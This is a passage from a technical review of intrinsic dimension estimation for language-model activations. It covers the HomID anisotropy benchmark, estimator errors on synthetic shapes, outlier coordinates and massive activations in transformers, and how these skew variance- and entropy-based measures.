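Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument about language models, and it does cover last-token activations. A model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many prompts of any given length, and the set of all finite prompts is countable. Each prompt and position gives one activation in each layer. The possible activations are then a countable set of separate points, and any probability distribution over them puts a positive probability $c$ on each point that can occur. However small the ball around such a point, it holds at least $c$, so

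$$0\;\le\;\frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r}\;\le\;\frac{\log c}{\log r}\;\longrightarrow\;0\qquad\text{as } r\to 0.$$

The pointwise dimension is zero in every layer. The proof needs no assumption about Lipschitz functions or about which positions a layer reads.

One objection is that this argument would also assign dimension zero to any dataset on a disk, including photographs, because a computer stores every number with finite precision. Schulte and Rügamer reply that the light in an image varies continuously and only the recording makes it discrete, whereas there is nothing comparable to interpolate between two words. The distinction is fair, but it concerns what the data represent more than how a sample of them behaves.

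A set of separate points may well look continuous at the distances an estimator can measure. A square metre of dots one millimetre apart has dimension zero, but the number of dots in circles of a few centimetres grows with the square of the radius. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and the points in a sample of 10,000 are much farther apart than neighbouring points in the full set. An estimate of 12 for such a sample can correctly describe how the points fill space over a certain range of distances.

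The positive number that a researcher reports for text cannot approximate the limiting dimension, which is zero whether the estimates rise, fall or stay level. Schulte and Rügamer are therefore right that estimates on language models do not measure the quantity in the textbook definition, but this does not make rising estimates more suspect than others. The zero limit also removes the remaining support for treating a change of metric as harmless, which relied on the limit staying the same when the metric changes. For text the limit is zero under every metric, but the reported estimate depends on a particular range of distances, and stretching one coordinate alters that range.

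## Synthetic tests where the true dimension is known

Nobody knows the true dimension of a cloud of activations, so when two estimates on a real model disagree, the data alone cannot show which is wrong. Researchers therefore measure an estimator's error on synthetic data whose dimension they choose. The standard test shapes, also used in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, are mostly spheres, normal distributions and surfaces such as the Möbius strip. Das, Iosue and Albert (2025), in *HomID*, object that these shapes have little or no anisotropy and therefore make estimators look more robust than they are. They built a benchmark to test anisotropy separately.

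### Shapes that look the same from every point

Stretching a sphere produces an anisotropic test shape, but it also makes the surface bend more sharply at the tips than along the sides and spreads the points unevenly. If an estimator fails on this shape, the cause could be the anisotropy, the varying curvature or the uneven density.

To avoid this, Das and colleagues use homogeneous spaces, shapes that look the same around every point. A sphere is the simplest example, because a rotation can move any point to any other and leave the sphere unchanged. The HomID shapes share this symmetry, and the team samples them by drawing random orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections), which makes the density constant. Unlike a sphere, the HomID shapes curve more in some directions than in others, as a cylinder curves around its circumference but not along its length.

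The benchmark has five embeddings, each a way of writing such a shape as a list of coordinates. The sizes in the last column follow from the formulas for each shape.

| Embedding | What each point represents | Coordinates | Example: dimension, number of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| St (Matrix) | $k$ perpendicular unit vectors in $n$-dimensional space | The entries of the vectors | $n=10$, $k=4$: 30, 40 |
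| St (Vec) | The same kind of object | The $k\times k$ determinants that describe the subspace, plus a separate $k\times k$ orthogonal matrix | $n=10$, $k=4$: 30, 226 |
| Gr (Proj) | A $k$-dimensional subspace | The entries of the matrix that projects onto it | $n=10$, $k=4$: 24, 100 |
| Gr (Vec) | A $k$-dimensional subspace with an orientation | The $k\times k$ determinants | $n=10$, $k=4$: 24, 210 |
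| Flag (Vec) | Two subspaces, one inside the other | Products of two sets of determinants | $n=6$, dimensions 3 and 2: 11, 300 |

"Anisotropy" has a narrower meaning here than in most work on language models. In a small neighbourhood of radius $r$ on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface, the covariance matrix is approximately

$$C(r)\approx\frac{r^2}{d+2}\,\Pi+r^4Q,$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the $d$ directions along the surface and $Q$ depends on how the surface bends. The first term gives every direction along the surface the same variance. The anisotropy is in the second term, which adds small variances in directions that leave the surface. Das and colleagues checked this by comparing each shape with a sphere that had the same intrinsic dimension, number of coordinates and number of points. On the spheres, the local variances were nearly equal up to the true dimension and then dropped sharply.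 On the HomID shapes, a noticeable tail remained after the drop. A benchmark of this kind tests uneven bending, which is a different problem from a coordinate with an enormous range.

### Errors of six estimators

Das and colleagues tested TwoNN, MLE, ABID, local PCA, the correlation integral and DANCo. Local PCA finds the principal components of each point's neighbours and takes the dimension to be the number of components before the steepest drop in variance. The correlation integral counts the pairs of points within a given distance and measures how fast that count grows as the distance increases. DANCo compares the distances and angles among neighbours with those expected in each candidate dimension.

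The main sweeps used 100 to 10,000 points and many neighbourhood sizes, with three random seeds per setting. The team ran DANCo, which is slow, on at most 2,000 points. Every method gave one estimate per point, and the team averaged these. TwoNN is usually fitted once to the whole cloud, but here the team fitted it separately to the ratios in each neighbourhood, often of 100 points.

The table gives the mean error as a fraction of the true dimension, ignoring its sign. The last column keeps the sign, so a negative value means underestimation.

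| Estimator | Gr (Proj) | Gr (Vec) | Flag (Vec) | St (Matrix) | St (Vec) | Average | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Local PCA | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | +0.05 |
| MLE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| ABID | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| Correlation integral | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
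| DANCo | 0.19 | 0.14 | 5.47 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.22 | +1.10 |

With an underestimate of 0.12, a true dimension of 24 is estimated as about 21. DANCo's average is misleading because it comes almost entirely from Flag (Vec), where the estimates were more than six times too high. Without that embedding, its average error is 0.15, between those of TwoNN and MLE. The spreads that Das and colleagues report beside these errors measure variation between points within a sample, not how precisely the averages are known, so small differences between methods, such as the one between TwoNN and local PCA, mean little.

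Estimators also make mistakes on spheres, so anisotropy can't account for all of these errors. Das and colleagues made a fairer comparison by dividing the error on each HomID shape by the error on its matched sphere. They found that the methods almost always did worse on HomID, except on Gr (Vec), and saw a similar pattern when they compared HomID with normal distributions and flat spaces. However, the ratio can be large even when the difference in error is small. If the error rises from 0.02 on a sphere to 0.04 on a HomID shape, it has doubled, but at 24 dimensions the estimate has moved by only about half a dimension.

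For TwoNN, the comparison depends on the neighbourhood size. When the neighbourhood included the whole cloud, TwoNN's error relative to the matched sphere was 6% higher for Gr (Proj), 1% higher for Gr (Vec), 18% lower for both Stiefel embeddings (labelled St) and 32% lower for Flag (Vec). Das and colleagues warn against reading the lower errors as better performance, because most methods still had large errors in that setting. But researchers usually fit TwoNN once to the whole cloud of activations, and for that use the benchmark offers little evidence that uneven bending adds to the error.

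In that setting, the correlation integral's error on the matched spheres was within 1.5% of its error on every embedding except Flag (Vec). Its low estimates, about a quarter of the true dimension, therefore seem to be due more to a general weakness with these settings than to anisotropy.

### Rescaled coordinates and added noise

The first stress test multiplied each coordinate by its own random factor, drawn uniformly between $1-\epsilon/2$ and $1+\epsilon/2$. This rescaling doesn't change the true dimension. At the strongest setting the team reports, $\epsilon=1.998$, the factors ranged from 0.001 to 1.999.

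Most estimates on the HomID shapes barely changed, with St (Matrix) as the main exception. MLE estimates on MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images, were similarly stable. But errors on spheres grew a great deal. Das and colleagues conclude that the HomID shapes were already so hard that further distortion made little difference.

Redundancy may explain the contrast just as well. A 24-dimensional sphere needs only 25 coordinates, so if it lies along the coordinate axes, shrinking one coordinate almost removes a direction. In the example above, the 24 dimensions of Gr (Vec) are spread over 210 coordinates, so shrinking a few leaves many others that vary with the same directions. In a rough calculation for a flat 24-dimensional patch with a participation ratio of 24, the strongest rescaling lowers the ratio to about 22 if the patch is spread at random over 210 coordinates, and to about 13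 if each direction has its own coordinate. St (Matrix) is the exception among the five, which is consistent with its having the fewest spare coordinates. MNIST has many, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

This test also provides little evidence about outlier dimensions, because it multiplies no coordinate by more than 2. Many coordinates end up near the largest scale and a few shrink to almost nothing, whereas an outlier dimension in a transformer can exceed nearly all the others by orders of magnitude. For uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, the strongest HomID rescaling lowers the participation ratio to about five ninths of its value. In the invented 21-coordinate cloud, the ratio would fall from 21 to about 12, but stretching a single coordinate a hundredfold lowered it to 1.004. HomID therefore does not test the calculation that TwoNN can withstand such a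 coordinate until its spread becomes comparable with the number of points.

In the second stress test, Das and colleagues added random noise with one of three covariance matrices. The noise was equally strong in all coordinates, stronger in some coordinates than others but uncorrelated, or correlated across coordinates. They gave all three the same total variance, so only the distribution of that variance over directions differed.

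Most estimates changed only when the noise was about as large as the data. At low and moderate levels, the three kinds of noise had indistinguishable effects. At the highest levels, anisotropic noise consistently led to underestimates. Theory predicts this for a cloud with unequal variances, since the estimator's input is then mostly noise. The variances were only moderately unequal. With many coordinates, the participation ratio of the noise alone would be about three quarters of the number of coordinates for the uncorrelated version and half for the correlated one.

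Some estimates stayed flat as the noise increased, and others improved. Das and colleagues suggest that, for some methods, the original data were already indistinguishable from noise. An estimate may therefore stay the same when the data are perturbed only because it was already uninformative.

### How local PCA and ABID go wrong

Local PCA estimates dimension from a drop in variance, which Das and colleagues found at the true dimension on an undistorted sphere. As they rescaled the sphere's coordinates, the drop shrank and then disappeared. On Gr (Proj), there was still a sharp drop, but at the wrong component. A misplaced drop is more dangerous than a missing one because a clear drop looks trustworthy. Not every HomID shape behaved the same way.

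A smaller neighbourhood should help because, by the covariance formula, halving its radius cuts the variance caused by bending to a quarter, relative to the variance along the surface. But in 24 dimensions, as in the synthetic 21-coordinate cloud, no sample of practical size is large enough to halve the radius.

ABID's estimate is the inverse of the average squared cosine, and the cosines should be distributed symmetrically around zero. On rescaled spheres and HomID shapes, the distribution became lopsided. A related analysis of DANCo's angles found too many neighbours in similar directions. If the cosines in 24 dimensions averaged 0.1 instead of 0, with the same spread, the average squared cosine would rise from 1/24, or 0.042, to 0.052, and the estimate would fall from 24 to 19.

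Unequal variances within the neighbourhood also lower ABID's estimate, even if the cosines stay symmetric. For two independent vectors from a cloud whose covariance eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$, the average squared inner product is $\sum\lambda_i^2$, and the average product of their squared lengths is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2$. If the lengths vary little, this gives

$$E[\cos^2\theta]\approx\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}=\frac{1}{PR}.$$

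ABID is therefore close to a participation ratio computed within a neighbourhood. A shared offset does not affect it, but a coordinate that dominates the differences among a point's neighbours will still pull the ABID estimate towards 1.

### Local anisotropy as the suspected cause

Das and colleagues also looked for properties of the whole cloud that might predict the errors. They measured total variance, correlations between coordinates, global anisotropy, and estimates of local density and curvature. None had a statistically significant correlation with performance, though global anisotropy had a slight negative one, clearest for DANCo and ABID.

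Their measure of global anisotropy is the variance of the covariance eigenvalues divided by their squared mean. With $D$ coordinates, this equals $D/PR-1$, so they in effect found no clear relationship between the participation ratio and the error. This fits the theory, in which TwoNN can give almost the same estimate even when the participation ratio falls sharply. The two kinds of anisotropy differ in St (Matrix). By symmetry, all its coordinates have equal variance and no two are correlated, so the cloud as a whole is perfectly isotropic, but TwoNN still underestimated its dimension by about 10%.

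Because of this symmetry, every coordinate in St (Matrix) and Gr (Vec) has the same variance, apart from any unused coordinates added to enlarge the space. The null result therefore cannot show what happens when one coordinate has a hundred times the range of the rest. Global anisotropy may be harmless within the range HomID covers but still matter far outside it.

Das and colleagues instead suspect local anisotropy. They propose a mechanism based on the difference between straight-line distance and distance along the surface. On a cylinder of radius 1, two points one unit apart around the circumference are 0.96 apart in a straight line, while two points one unit apart along the length are still 1 apart. A nearest-neighbour method is therefore slightly more likely to pick neighbours around the bend. Such small distortions can matter because, in high dimensions, TwoNN depends on distance ratios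 that differ from 1 by only a few percent.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. For one sample of each shape, the team compared the distribution of TwoNN's distance ratios with the distributions for two matched spheres, one undistorted and one at the strongest rescaling. In four of the five cases, the HomID distribution was closer to that of the distorted sphere. But the largest departure from the undistorted sphere was on Gr (Vec), where TwoNN had its smallest average error, so a shift in the ratios evidently doesn't lead directly to a wrong estimate. Das and colleagues don't claim to have proved that local anisotropy causes the errors, and they don't explain the good results on Gr (Vec).

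### Underestimation without anisotropy

High dimension alone can cause errors at least as large as those in HomID. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 18 shapes, with 100 random samples for each setting. These are their mean estimates for spheres with 500 evenly spread points:

| True dimension | TwoNN | MLE | DANCo | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 | 4.78 | 6.18 | 5.03 |
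| 10 | 9.17 | 8.25 | 11.16 | 10.10 |
| 20 | 15.90 | 13.54 | 20.13 | 19.76 |

At 20 dimensions, TwoNN is 20% too low on a perfectly round shape, a larger error than its average on any HomID embedding. The bias also makes a true doubling from 10 to 20 dimensions appear as a rise of about 73%. TwoNN improved with 2,000 points but was still inaccurate on the high-dimensional shapes. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019) addresses the same problem, a neighbourhood with no more points than dimensions, and proposes using the distances among all the points instead of relying on very small neighbourhoods.

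DANCo and local PCA do much better in this table because they use information that the distance-based methods don't. DANCo simulates samples of the same size in each candidate dimension, so its reference data are just as sparse. Local PCA needs only about as many neighbours as there are dimensions. But both methods also underestimated the dimension of the high-dimensional spheres and balls when Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux sampled the shapes unevenly. A neighbourhood in a sparse region can include distant points, and the few components that point towards them then dominate the local variance.

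Changing a sphere's curvature by varying its radius from 0.01 to 100 left the estimates almost unchanged, because the neighbours cover the same fraction of the sphere at any size. Variation in curvature within a shape was more damaging. On a three-dimensional shape with a slightly rippled surface that needs six coordinates, local PCA estimated 5.83 dimensions from 500 points, while MLE estimated 3.36. Curvature also made noise more harmful, because the large neighbourhoods needed to reduce the effect of noise are no longer flat.

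Small samples were less of a problem in low dimensions. On a five-dimensional sphere, TwoNN had little bias even with a few hundred points, and all eight methods approached the true value as the sample grew. Once Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise, more points no longer improved the results. On high-dimensional shapes, TwoNN went from underestimating to overestimating as the sample grew, because noise affects the estimate more when neighbours are closer. In some of these tests, the estimate was nearly right only because the two errors cancelled.

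Good results on synthetic shapes also did not carry over to recorded data. On ISOLET, a collection of spoken letters with 616 measurements per recording, researchers expect a dimension between 16 and 22, though nobody knows the true value. TwoNN gave 9.1. Local PCA and a curvature-adjusted version of it, which had been among the best methods on synthetic data, gave 34.4 and 54.2. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux blame the many small but non-zero variances in high-dimensional recordings. They did not centre or scale the measurements, so unequal scales may also have contributed.

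### What existing benchmarks lack

Tempczyk, Filipiak and colleagues (2026) describe this gap as a general problem in *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*. Researchers test estimators either on simple synthetic data with a known dimension or on realistic data whose dimension is unknown. The paper covers estimators built on neural networks, which have the additional weakness that a network designed for images may give a different answer from one designed for another kind of data, even when the underlying shape is the same.

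Tempczyk and colleagues propose representing the same shape as several kinds of data, such as images, so that methods designed for different data can be tested on the same task. They also propose making harder versions of popular datasets, each aimed at a particular property. *Estimating local intrinsic dimension via density estimation* (Tempczyk, 2025) lists the properties his benchmark targets: uneven sampling, curvature, boundaries, thin structures, shapes that lie close together, and sample size. Thin structures are the closest to the outlier problem, differing from it only in overall scale. Across the suite, Tempczyk and colleagues found that accuracy on simple shapes did not transfer to other kinds of data and that leading methods failed under targeted tests.

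The third remedy applies a transformation whose effect on the dimension is known and checks whether the estimate changes by the right amount. It does not require knowing the true dimension, so it could work directly on activations. If an estimator gives 12 for a cloud of activations, adding three independent coordinates of ordinary size should raise the estimate to about 15, and multiplying one existing coordinate by 100 should leave it at 12. An estimator that fails the second check is reacting to the scale of a coordinate.

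## Outlier dimensions observed in models, and their effect on variance-based measures

The synthetic benchmarks have no coordinates with an extreme range, but the activations of many trained transformers do. Researchers first noticed the effect in cosine similarities. In 2019 Ethayarajh found a high average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens in several language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, any two words had a cosine similarity near 1. In later layers, two unrelated words were nearly as similar as two occurrences of the same word. These results seemed to show that the activations fill a narrow cone and that later layers keep little information about which word they represent.

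### The coordinates behind the cone

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates this similarity comes from. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The contribution of coordinate $i$ is the average of the $i$-th term over many random pairs, and the contributions sum to the average cosine. In a model with 768 coordinates, equal contributions would each be 0.13% of the total.

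The two researchers applied this to GPT-2 and XLNet, which predict text one token at a time, and to BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in masked words. Each model has 768 coordinates and 12 layers. They drew 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, which they had fed to the models in sequences of 128 tokens. These are the results for the two most anisotropic layers of each model:

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Second largest | Third largest |
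|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

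For comparison, they included two older models that give each word a single fixed vector. The average cosine in these models was at most 0.13, and no coordinate contributed much more than a tenth of it. When they removed the five coordinates that contributed most in the transformers, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. The cone therefore lies along a few axes, and the other 760 or so coordinates are close to isotropic by this measure.

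In XLNet's final layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180. The other 767 coordinates have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so together they form a vector of length about 21. If coordinate 667 were always exactly 180, the average cosine similarity between tokens would be about 0.99. The measured average is 0.88, so coordinate 667 must vary a great deal from token to token as well as adding a large shared offset.

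### Effects on cosine and Euclidean distance

A shared offset raises all the cosines alike, so a high average cosine does not show that one coordinate also determines which pairs are most similar. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel ran a second test in which they removed the coordinates that contributed most to the average and recalculated the cosines. They report $r^2$, the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones account for.

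Removing a single coordinate left cosines almost unrelated to the originals in XLNet's layer 12 ($r^2$ = 0.028) and BERT's layer 11 ($r^2$ = 0.046). GPT-2's last layer depended on more than one coordinate, with an $r^2$ of 0.819 after removing one and 0.232 after removing three. For the fixed word vectors, $r^2$ stayed at 0.93 or higher even after removing five. In every layer of all four transformers, the printed values for five removed coordinates are identical to those for three, so one of the two columns is probably wrong.

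Euclidean distance matters more for dimension estimates, and an appendix repeats the test with it, this time removing the coordinates with the highest variance. The two distances react differently:

| Model and layer | Coordinates removed | $r^2$, cosine | $r^2$, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.434 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 1 | 0.213 | 0.990 |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 1 | 0.894 | 0.990 |
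| GPT-2, layer 8 | 3 | 0.797 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 3 | 0.352 | 0.974 |

The behavior of BERT's layer 12 is consistent with an outlier that is mostly an offset shared across tokens, which dominates cosines but cancels in Euclidean distances. GPT-2's layer 8 shows the opposite pattern, and the first token of each sequence is a likely cause. In plots, the values of the highest-variance coordinates depend strongly on whether a token comes first in the sequence or is a full stop. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two sequences have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for two tokens from other positions.

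In sequences of 128 tokens, about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token. If these pairs are thousands of units apart and all other pairs are within about a hundred, the 1.6% supply nearly all the variation in distance. If the first token is extreme in three coordinates, removing one of them has little effect, because the other two still keep the same pairs far apart. Nearly all the variation disappears when all three are removed. Cosine is less sensitive to this because it divides by the length of each vector.

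On this account, nearest neighbours would hardly change despite an $r^2$ of 0.007, as in the invented cloud where 1% of the points have a huge value. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude more strongly that Euclidean distance in XLNet's most extreme layer effectively measures one coordinate. This may be true, given how much coordinate 667 varies. But the printed Euclidean values for XLNet and RoBERTa match those in the cosine table at every layer, so only the GPT-2 and BERT values are usable as evidence about Euclidean distance.

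### Massive activations in newer models

Sun, Chen and colleagues named the first-token pattern "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They found coordinates with values a thousand to a million times the typical size, according to the summary in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). These values occur on special tokens and delimiters, especially the first token, and hardly depend on the text.

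Later, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to one particular layer, and found such a layer in models of different sizes and families. In its main example, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is about as long as those of the other tokens until layer 7. There, the normalisation step before the MLP amplifies the first token more than the others, because this token has large values in the coordinates that the step weights most. The MLP then amplifies it much further, making the vector hundreds of times longer than before. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the huge vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle of the network.

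The first token's activation vector is also nearly the same for different texts. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so one text may start with "The" and another with "Janet", but after layer 7 the activations of these tokens point in almost the same direction. In a point cloud that pools all positions, the first tokens therefore form a tight clump very far from the other points.

### Differences between families, and the choice of tokens

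The size of these values seems to differ enormously between model families. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 models to find out where they represent a word's identity and its grammatical form. They fed whole sentences to each model and recorded the residual stream at a target word, using the last token if the word spanned several. They then calculated the fraction of principal components needed to explain fixed shares of the variance, from 50% to 95%.

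In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, this fraction fell gradually with depth. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it dropped sharply in the middle layers, where very few components accounted for even 95% of the variance, and recovered only in the last few layers. The drop coincided with extreme activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest absolute activation in the middle layers was about 8,000, while in Llama-3-8B it stayed around 30 to 40.

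We cannot tell from a maximum how many tokens reach it, but a value of 8,000 can dominate the total variance even if few do. Suppose that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 coordinates, one recorded activation in 20 has the value 8,000 in one coordinate, the rest are near zero there, and every other coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. The extreme coordinate then has a variance of about 3 million, and the other 1,535 together have about 38,000. A single principal component accounts for 99% of the total, although 19 tokens in 20 vary as much in the other coordinates as they would without the extreme value.

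Llama does have massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Llama 3 8B is normally a hundred or more times as long as the others. Llama probably differs from the other model families in Li and Subramani's data because of the choice of tokens. Llama's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) inserts a special start token before every text, and this token carries the massive activation. It is not a word, so it cannot be a target word in their data. The tokenisers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia add no start token by default, so the first word of a sentence is also the first token, and it enters the data whenever it is a target word. This explanation is inferred from the set-up and may not account for OLMo-2, but a table of peak values by family partly reflects which tokens the researchers kept.

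The activations also retained the information under study despite the collapse. Linear classifiers could predict a word's grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, with roughly 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at nearly every depth in English. Li and Subramani report that accuracy stayed high in the strongly compressed layers too. Changing the grammatical form by adding a vector to the activation worked less well in those layers, so the collapse may still have practical consequences.

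### How one token lowers the entropy of a whole layer

Other researchers had seen the same mid-layer drop in matrix-based entropy and named it a compression valley. One proposed explanation was that the model discards irrelevant information in its middle layers and keeps a compact summary. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give a simpler cause and partly prove it.

They put the activations of one prompt into a table $X$ with one row per token and do not subtract the mean. From its singular values $\sigma_j$ they calculate

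$$p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

$H$ is the matrix-based entropy. Its exponential is an effective rank, computed here from the squared singular values of uncentred data.

Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, and let $R$ be the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The squared singular values add up to $M+R$. The largest of them, $\sigma_1^2$, is the highest total that the rows' squared projections can reach along any one direction. Along the direction of the first token, its own row contributes $M$, and the other rows contribute some share $\alpha$ of $R$, which depends on how closely they align with it. Therefore

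$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R.$$

With $c=M/R$, dividing by $M+R$ gives a lower bound on the share of the leading direction:

$$p_1\ge p=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

For a given $p$, the entropy is highest when the remaining share, $1-p$, is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of $X$. This gives the upper bound

$$H\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

Take a prompt of 101 tokens in which the 100 ordinary tokens have equal lengths and all lie at right angles to the first, so that $\alpha=0$. The bounds are then:

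| Length of first token relative to the others | Share of leading direction, at least | Entropy in bits, at most | Effective rank, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.66 | 101 |
| 10 | 50% | 4.32 | 20 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.002 | 1.001 |

The ordinary tokens are the same in every line of the table. Even if they spread over 100 directions, the effective rank of the whole table still falls to about 1.

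Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use "anisotropy" in yet another sense, for $p_1$, the share of the leading direction. If the 100 ordinary tokens are also at right angles to one another, the average cosine between tokens is 0 at every ratio, which indicates perfect isotropy by that measure, even though $p_1$ rises to nearly 1.

The experiments used six models (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B) and about 7,500 maths word problems. In most of the models, the first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same depth. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the norm and the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. The results were similar on code, ordinary prose and harder maths problems. Three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a single prompt. In Pythia, the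 effect appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and persisted.

The bound is informative only where the measured entropy is close to it. In Pythia 410M, the entropy was well below the bound in the early layers but nearly equal to it in the middle layers, where the alignment term $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$. The entropy in the middle layers therefore depends almost entirely on one ratio of lengths.

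Gemma 7B confirms that the drop in entropy depends on the first token's length relative to the others. Its token vectors are already very long when they enter the first layer, and $c$ rises because the other tokens shrink, not because the first token grows. The other tokens grow again in the late layers. A list of peak activation values would not show this case, because the peak does not rise where the entropy falls.

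### Removing the massive activation

To test the causal claim, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked the MLP's contribution to the first token in the layers where the massive activation arises, without intervening on attention or the other tokens. In Llama 3 8B, doing this in the first layer alone was enough to keep the first token within twice the length of the others. The normalised entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sink, in which attention heads concentrate on the first token, also disappeared.

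In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the massive activation builds up in more than one stage. Blocking one stage weakened the compression, and blocking all of them eliminated it. In another experiment on Pythia 410M, clipping the extreme value to lower limits produced higher entropy. The link to attention sinks was weaker, and in some models the sinks persisted after the compression was gone.

These experiments strongly support the claim that massive activations cause the low entropy, but give less support to the further claim that the middle layers compress information about the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue for this compression partly because classifiers trained on activations do best at 25% to 75% of a model's depth, where the entropy is lowest. But the theorem does not limit how widely the ordinary tokens spread, and a classifier can do well in those layers even if those tokens are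 not compressed. Li and Subramani, who probably excluded the start token, found a gradual decline in Llama, which also suggests that the ordinary tokens do not collapse. One could test this directly by deleting the first row of $X$ and recalculating the entropy to see whether the valley remains. Unlike blocking the MLP, this would not alter what the later layers compute.

### A clipping test on eight models

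Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* that outliers made no difference to the same kind of measure. They tested for this because a few coordinates could dominate a covariance matrix. They propose the participation ratio and effective rank as part of a profile for comparing models, and divide both by the number of eigenvalues so that the maximum is 1. Their eight models are Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B.

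They took 100 prompts cut to 100 tokens each, drew 2,048 token activations at random and subtracted the mean. On average, the coordinate with the highest variance held about 9% of the total variance (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19% (4% to 31%). They then winsorised these five coordinates, clipping every value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Clipping did not change the order of the eight models on either measure (rank correlation 1.00), and the plotted participation ratios before and after clipping were indistinguishable. It also did not change the correlations between the measures and the models' scores on a pattern-completion task.

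The test detects only outlier coordinates with rare extreme values, because it clips each coordinate at three of its own standard deviations. Clipping lowers the variance by only 0.5% if a coordinate varies widely on all tokens and is roughly normally distributed, but by about 90% if it is near zero on 99 tokens in 100 and huge on the remaining one. The unchanged results therefore suggest that rare extreme values did not determine the two measures in these data, but they leave open whether coordinates with high variance across all tokens did.

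The variance shares suggest that such coordinates could affect variance-based measures. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the variance of any single coordinate, so a coordinate with a share $s$ of the total limits the participation ratio to at most $1/s^2$. A share of 9% gives a limit of 123 and a share of 17% gives 35, however evenly the thousands of other coordinates vary. A share of 1% imposes no practical limit. The effective rank is less sensitive, since the entropy bound above still allows a value of about 880 for a 17% share in a sample of 2,048 tokens. Some of the difference in participation ratio between the eight models could therefore come from a single coordinate. Deleting the top coordinates and recalculating would test this.

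Clipping at three standard deviations can also be too weak for a massive activation. Suppose again that one coordinate of Qwen2.5-1.5B is 8,000 on the first token and near zero elsewhere, but that each prompt now has 100 tokens. Clipping reduces the coordinate's variance from about 634,000 to 60,000. This is still more than the combined variance of all the other coordinates, which is 38,000, and the participation ratio would remain below 3.

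### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in their models, but also in which tokens they include, whether they subtract the mean and which layer they measure:

| Measurement | Tokens | Centred | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani, principal components | Target words, probably without Llama's start token | Yes, if they used standard principal component analysis | All | Collapse in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia; gradual decline in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 |
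| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, entropy | All tokens of one prompt | No | All | Collapse in the middle layers of all six models |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, by layer | All tokens of 100 prompts | Yes | All | One dominant direction in the middle layers of all eight models |
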